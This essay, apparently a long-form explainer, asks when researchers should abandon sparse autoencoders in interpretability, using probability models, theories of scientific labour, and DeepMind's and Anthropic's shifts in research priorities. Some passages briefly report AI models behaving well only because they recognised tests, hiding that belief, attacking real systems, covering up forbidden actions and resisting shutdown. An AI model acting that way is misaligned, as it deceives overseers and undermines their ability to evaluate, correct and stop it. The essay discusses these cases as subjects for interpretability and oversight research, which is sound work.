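Probability can answer part of Feyerabend's question. Suppose a method is equally likely to have plateaued or stalled, and that a plateaued method will produce no clear advance, while a stalled one has a 30% chance of producing one each year. Among 2,000 such methods, 1,000 have plateaued and 1,000 have stalled. Of the stalled methods, 700 still have no advance after one year, 490 after two, and 343 after three. After three years, then, 1,343 methods have had no advance, and 1,000 of them have plateaued. For a method with no advance in three years, the probability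 of a plateau has risen from 50% to about 74%.

In general, with even odds at the start and a yearly chance *c* of an advance in a stalled method, the probability after *t* barren years is

P(plateau) = 1 / (1 + (1 − *c*)^*t*)

Suppose the field has cut its effort, so a stalled method's yearly chance of progress is 15%. After three years, 614 of the 1,000 stalled methods would still have made no progress, and the probability that a method without progress had plateaued would be only 62%.

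| Barren years | P(plateau) at full effort | P(plateau) at reduced effort | Chance of an advance next year if full effort continues | Chance next year if the reduced field returns to full effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 15% | 15% |
| 3 | 74% | 62% | 8% | 11% |
| 6 | 89% | 73% | 3% | 8% |
| 10 | 97% | 84% | 1% | 5% |

A field that leaves therefore loses the evidence that would show whether it was right to leave. If everybody stops working on the technique, there is no chance of an advance, so the probability of a plateau stays where it was however many years pass. People who count those years as evidence will become more confident of a plateau without learning anything. In the example, six years at reduced effort justify 73% confidence, but someone who overlooked the cut in effort would arrive at 89%.

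The fourth column shows why researchers shouldn't just wait a little longer. Each year without an advance makes one less likely the next year. Suppose an advance is worth ten times what the community gives up for a year of work, including what the same people could have achieved elsewhere. The work is then worthwhile only while the chance of an advance is above 10%, which in this example means leaving after two years without one. If an advance is worth thirty times as much as a year of work, the right time to leave is after six. The limit therefore depends on what the researchers hope to gain as well as on the state of the method.

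The 30% is the weakest part of the calculation because nobody knows how quickly a stalled method should recover. If half of all stalled methods have a 30% yearly chance of an advance and the other half only 5%, six years without one raise the probability of a plateau to 70% instead of 89%. A method that needs a new instrument or faster computers may have almost no chance of an advance until they arrive. If the yearly chance is 2%, even twenty years without an advance raise the probability of a plateau to only 60%. The calculation would have been little help to anyone judging Prout's programme in 1860.

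A benchmark that misses half of all real advances has the same effect as halving the yearly chance of an advance, so years without progress on the noisier SAE benchmarks should count for less. But AI agents can now run many more experiments in a year. Cammarata, who went back to single neurons, wants to test explanations "at agentic scale". If agents doubled the yearly chance to 60%, a single year without progress would raise the probability of a plateau to 71%. It therefore makes more sense to count serious attempts than years.

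### Why a community can do better than an individual

A community can keep some people working on a technique while others leave it, whereas an individual has to choose. The philosopher Alan Musgrave made this point about Lakatos in 1976, arguing that a community can put more of its people on progressive programmes without asking everyone to abandon the others.

In his model in *The Division of Cognitive Labor* (1990), Philip Kitcher assumed that each additional person working on a method raises its chance of success, but by less than the person before. Past some point, another researcher would add less to the leading method than to a weaker rival. The table gives an invented example with ten researchers and two methods that succeed or fail independently.

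| People on the leading method and its rival | Leading method succeeds | Rival succeeds | At least one succeeds | Chance of success per person, leading method and rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 and 0 | 60% | – | 60% | 6.0% and – |
| 9 and 1 | 59% | 12% | 64% | 6.6% and 12.0% |
| 8 and 2 | 58% | 20% | 66.4% | 7.3% and 10.0% |
| 7 and 3 | 56% | 24% | 66.6% | 8.0% and 8.0% |

If all ten scientists join the method most likely to succeed, the community has a 60% chance of success. Kitcher pointed out that ambition can prevent this crowding. If the scientists behind a successful method share the credit equally, one of the ten can double their expected share by moving to the rival method. Scientists keep moving until the expected shares are equal, with seven on the first method and three on the rival, which is also the best division for the community in this example. In other cases, the division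 that ambition produces may not be the best one, but it can still be better than having everyone back the method most likely to succeed.

Michael Strevens, in *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science* (2003), examined how scientists actually share credit. Nearly all of it goes to whoever makes a discovery first. This makes the weaker method less attractive, since its supporters may succeed and still come second. In the example, if either method is equally likely to be first when both succeed, people stop switching when eight work on the stronger method and two on the weaker. Strevens argued that favouring the stronger method in this way is often good for society, because a second discovery of the same thing adds little.

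Both models assume that scientists know each method's chances and how many people are working on it. In *Robustness and Idealization in Models of Cognitive Labor* (2011), Ryan Muldoon and Michael Weisberg relaxed these assumptions in computer simulations, and the results became much less favourable. This problem is especially serious when a field is deciding whether a method has plateaued, because people then disagree about the method's chance of success. The assumption that the first few people on a method contribute most can also fail. One person with a small budget cannot test whether SAEs improve at the width of OpenAI's largest, so a weaker method may need a minimum amount of support to be useful at all.

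Kevin Zollman modeled a community that has to learn each method's chances of success as it works. Researchers choose between an established method and a newer one that is in fact slightly better. Each researcher uses whichever method currently seems better, then updates their beliefs based on their own results and those of the colleagues they are in contact with. If everyone comes to believe the newer method is worse, nobody tries it again, so no further evidence can correct the mistake.

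A community can easily abandon a better method after a few bad results. Suppose the established method works 50% of the time and the new one 55%. In a trial of ten attempts, the new method will succeed four times or fewer about 26% of the time, and so look worse than the old one. If everyone hears of this result at once, they may all abandon the new method, but researchers who haven't heard of it can keep producing evidence. Zollman found that sparsely connected communities settled on the better method more often than fully connected ones, although they took longer. Stubborn researchers, who needed a lot of evidence to change their minds, had a similar effect. But communities that were both sparsely connected and stubborn did badly, because the disagreement lasted too long.

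His historical example is the idea that bacteria cause stomach ulcers. In 1954 Eddy Palmer reported that he had found no bacteria in stomach samples from more than 1,000 patients. Palmer's result led most researchers to give up on the idea, which ended most of the work that could have shown the result was wrong. Barry Marshall and Robin Warren revived the idea in the 1980s and later won a Nobel Prize for it.

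*In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) found that limiting communication helps only when learning is hard, meaning that the community is small, trials are short and the methods differ little. Interpretability may meet some of these conditions, since few groups can train SAEs on leading models. Hiding negative results would still be a poor remedy, because other groups would waste time repeating the failures. Paying a few people to continue would preserve the disagreement with less wasted effort.

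Individuals have some reason to leave this job to others, because the person who stays bears the risk while everybody benefits from the evidence. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, a defence of the field, suggests that someone who would rather wait and see should hope that somebody else takes the contrary position. But if everyone waits, nobody will take that position.

### DeepMind's two decisions

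Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced in March 2025 that it was cutting back SAE research, and published its experiments on harmful requests at the same time. In the discussion with Marks, a team member said those experiments were only one of several reasons. Other attempts to use SAEs for practical tasks, such as removing knowledge from a model, had failed. Researchers kept finding faults, such as missing concepts and latents that stayed inactive when they should have responded. The few successes seemed contrived or involved discovery, and the team member thought good uses for an excellent tool shouldn't be so hard to find.

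Marks agreed that poor reconstruction and unclear latents counted against SAEs, but he thought that when a method that ignores a model's internals solves a task better, interpretability as a whole becomes less valuable, and an improved SAE might not have helped. He counted linear probes as such a method when people use them only as classifiers. He also thought that how far people should change their minds depended on what they had hoped for. Many had seen SAEs as a step towards a complete and accurate list of everything a model represents, and they had good reason to be disappointed. Marks was less disappointed because he had treated SAEs as a sophisticated way of grouping activations.

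The same discussion includes a small example of a question that a departing team left unresolved. The team had released a new training penalty that discouraged latents from being active too often. A commenter suspected that the penalty might break up real signals that are active most of the time. A team member found this plausible and said they would probably have checked the method further if they had been continuing with SAEs. Sun and colleagues were still working on the question, and later in 2025 they found that many frequently active latents do carry real information.

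In December 2025, a team at Google DeepMind described a broader change, from trying to reverse-engineer networks completely to what it called pragmatic interpretability. Under this approach, each project should serve a goal that matters for the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at most kinds of thinking. Researchers should measure progress towards that goal with a proxy task, an objective test on today's models. They should start with the simplest method that might work and develop a new one only after simple methods have failed.

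The team's main example came from Anthropic's tests of its model Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which the rate of misaligned behaviour unexpectedly fell to 0%. The model had become much better at recognising tests and was behaving well because it recognised them. When researchers weakened this recognition by steering, the rate rose to about 8%. Their best steering direction came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and SAEs did not provide a better one despite years of work on them.

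DeepMind's team also set a time limit. For projects driven by curiosity, it aims to find out within two weeks whether a direction is working. A project that reaches its limit without a proxy task may get one extension. The limit applies to a single project, where stopping too early does little harm because somebody can easily try again. The team admits that the right length varies, and its own essay describes a project that the rule might have ended. That project, supervised by Jack Lindsey of Anthropic, spent a month or two on the vague question of what a model's "Assistant" character is, with no clear goal, and eventually found a direction in the activations that seemed to represent the character. DeepMind's team concedes that the project might have gone nowhere if it had started from a proxy task, but thinks that Lindsey's group can take more risks because of its good judgement and early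 access to new models.

### The case for staying

DeepMind's Neel Nanda, one of the founders of the field, thinks the most ambitious vision of interpretability is probably dead, according to the podcast host Wiblin's summary of his view. Leo Gao, the lead author of OpenAI's study of SAEs on GPT-4, disagreed in December 2025 in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*. He argued that full understanding makes it easier to tell apart explanations that predict the same outward behaviour, such as that a model is honest or that it is only pretending to be. He compared it to using a debugger, which shows what a program is doing at every step, instead of printing a few values and guessing. He also argued that people who know why a safety method works are more likely to know when it will stop working on future models.

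Gao also pointed to recent progress, but with a different technique. He and his colleagues at OpenAI had trained language models in which most of the connections were fixed at zero. The circuits that performed simple tasks in these models were about 16 times smaller than in ordinary models that predicted text equally well. But the models needed 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of the same ability. The two teams had much the same facts, but Gao's team saw this as a problem to work on, while DeepMind's team saw no sign that such methods would become efficient enough for the leading models.

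Other critics objected to the way the pragmatic approach measures progress. *the pragmatic interpretability trap* argues that interpretability methods have to compete against methods that don't require the extra work of studying a model's internals. The projects that survive are then the ones that win these comparisons, whether or not they helped anyone understand the model. This is a risk if every project has to beat a baseline. DeepMind's team partly allows for it, because a proxy task can also test understanding, such as finding a goal that other researchers have hidden in a model. The team also described full reverse-engineering as one bet among several and did not ask everyone to stop working on it.

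Some people kept working on SAEs, so the field could still learn from further failures and successes. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) included a new variant in June, the turn-averaged SAE, and called SAEs a valuable tool. Shallow Review's *Reverse engineering* estimates that the equivalent of 100 to 200 people work full-time on reverse-engineering networks, though that category is much broader than SAEs.

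### Natural language autoencoders as an alternative

A team may also leave a method because a better one has come along. Anthropic's natural language autoencoder (NLA) translates activations into English using two copies of the language model under study. One learns to describe an activation, the other learns to rebuild the activation from the description, and training rewards both for accurate reconstruction. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) presents the NLA as an answer to a weakness of earlier tools, including SAEs, whose outputs "don't speak for themselves" and need an expert to interpret them.

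Nothing in the training directly rewards a description for being readable or true, but Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the descriptions became more informative during training in all three models they tested. Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, NLAs revealed cases in which the model believed it was being tested but did not write this down. The team also had AI agents try to work out what was wrong with a deliberately misaligned model. Agents with NLAs did better than the baselines and could succeed without the model's training data. This is useful because searching the training data had been a strong rival to SAEs in the earlier exercise that Marks cited.

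The main worry is that the descriptions may be false. *The pragmatic interpretability trap* objects that nobody can trace which part of an activation led to which words, and that the describing model may fabricate the thoughts an auditor is looking for. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked their case studies with independent methods, and anyone relying on an NLA for an important decision would have to do the same.

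Subhash Kantamneni and Samuel Marks, who both worked on NLAs, had taken part in the argument over SAEs. Kantamneni led the comparison with linear probes, and Marks defended SAEs against some of DeepMind's conclusions. They could find the new method more promising without deciding that SAEs had plateaued.

Besides NLAs, another alternative is the Jacobian lens, which estimates how small changes in an activation would affect the model's later output and uses this to list the concepts the activation represents. In the October *Circuits Updates*, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) reported an improved version that more reliably found the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning.

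### Anthropic's change and the reasons compared

When Anthropic's interpretability team announced its new priorities on 3 December 2026, the reasons Lindsey gave were mostly about changes in AI models rather than the record of any one technique. Safety researchers often rely on reading the reasoning a model writes out, which is becoming less informative. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported a similar change between two of its own models. Claude and other AI systems have also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. Investigators want to know what a model was "thinking" when it did these things, and interpretability researchers are well placed to help.

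The decline in written reasoning also weakens part of DeepMind's case from a year earlier. Its team had investigated why Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes resisted shutdown. Reading the model's reasoning was enough to suggest that conflicting instructions had confused Gemini, and clearer instructions solved the problem. If models write down less of their reasoning, such simple methods will work less often, and methods that examine activations will become more valuable even if they have not improved.

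The table sorts the main reasons that the two teams gave.

| Reason | Team and date | Kind of reason |
|---|---|---|
| SAEs failed at several practical tasks | DeepMind, March 2025 | Possible ceiling |
| SAEs miss concepts and have unreliable latents | DeepMind, March 2025 | Possible ceiling |
| Reconstruction error shows no sign of going away | DeepMind, December 2025 | Possible ceiling |
| Probes and simple steering do as well or better | DeepMind, both dates | Better alternative |
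| Models now behave in ways worth studying directly | DeepMind, December 2025 | Better alternative |
| AGI may be only two to five years away | DeepMind, December 2025 | Urgency |
| Written reasoning is becoming less informative | Anthropic, December 2026 | Urgency |
| Real incidents need investigation | Anthropic, December 2026 | Urgency |

Only the first three reasons could be evidence that SAEs have plateaued, and each is also compatible with a stall. DeepMind's team did not treat them as decisive. It wrote in December 2025 that its strongest argument was that the new approach seemed to be having an impact. The team also thought SAEs were useful, but not useful enough to justify how much effort the field was putting into them. In Kitcher's terms, too many people were working on one method, which can be true even when the method is still improving.

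The argument from urgency would hold even if SAEs were certain to succeed eventually. Suppose a stalled method will take eight years to achieve what its supporters hope for, but the decisions it should inform must be made within five. A team that cares about those decisions should leave, while a university group with a longer horizon might reasonably stay. DeepMind's team wanted its work to be useful within about ten years and gave extra weight to the next two to five. It also said it would prefer projects with quick feedback even if AGI were twenty years away, so its approach does not depend entirely on short timelines.

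Funders and students would be wrong to treat two leading teams' changes of course as two judgments that the method is finished, because much of what moved the teams was not evidence about whether the method had reached its limit. Time alone is not much better evidence so far. Even if SAEs had not advanced at all in the 21 months between DeepMind's first decision and Anthropic's announcement, the earlier calculation would raise the probability of a plateau from 50% to 65% at full effort, or to 57% at reduced effort.
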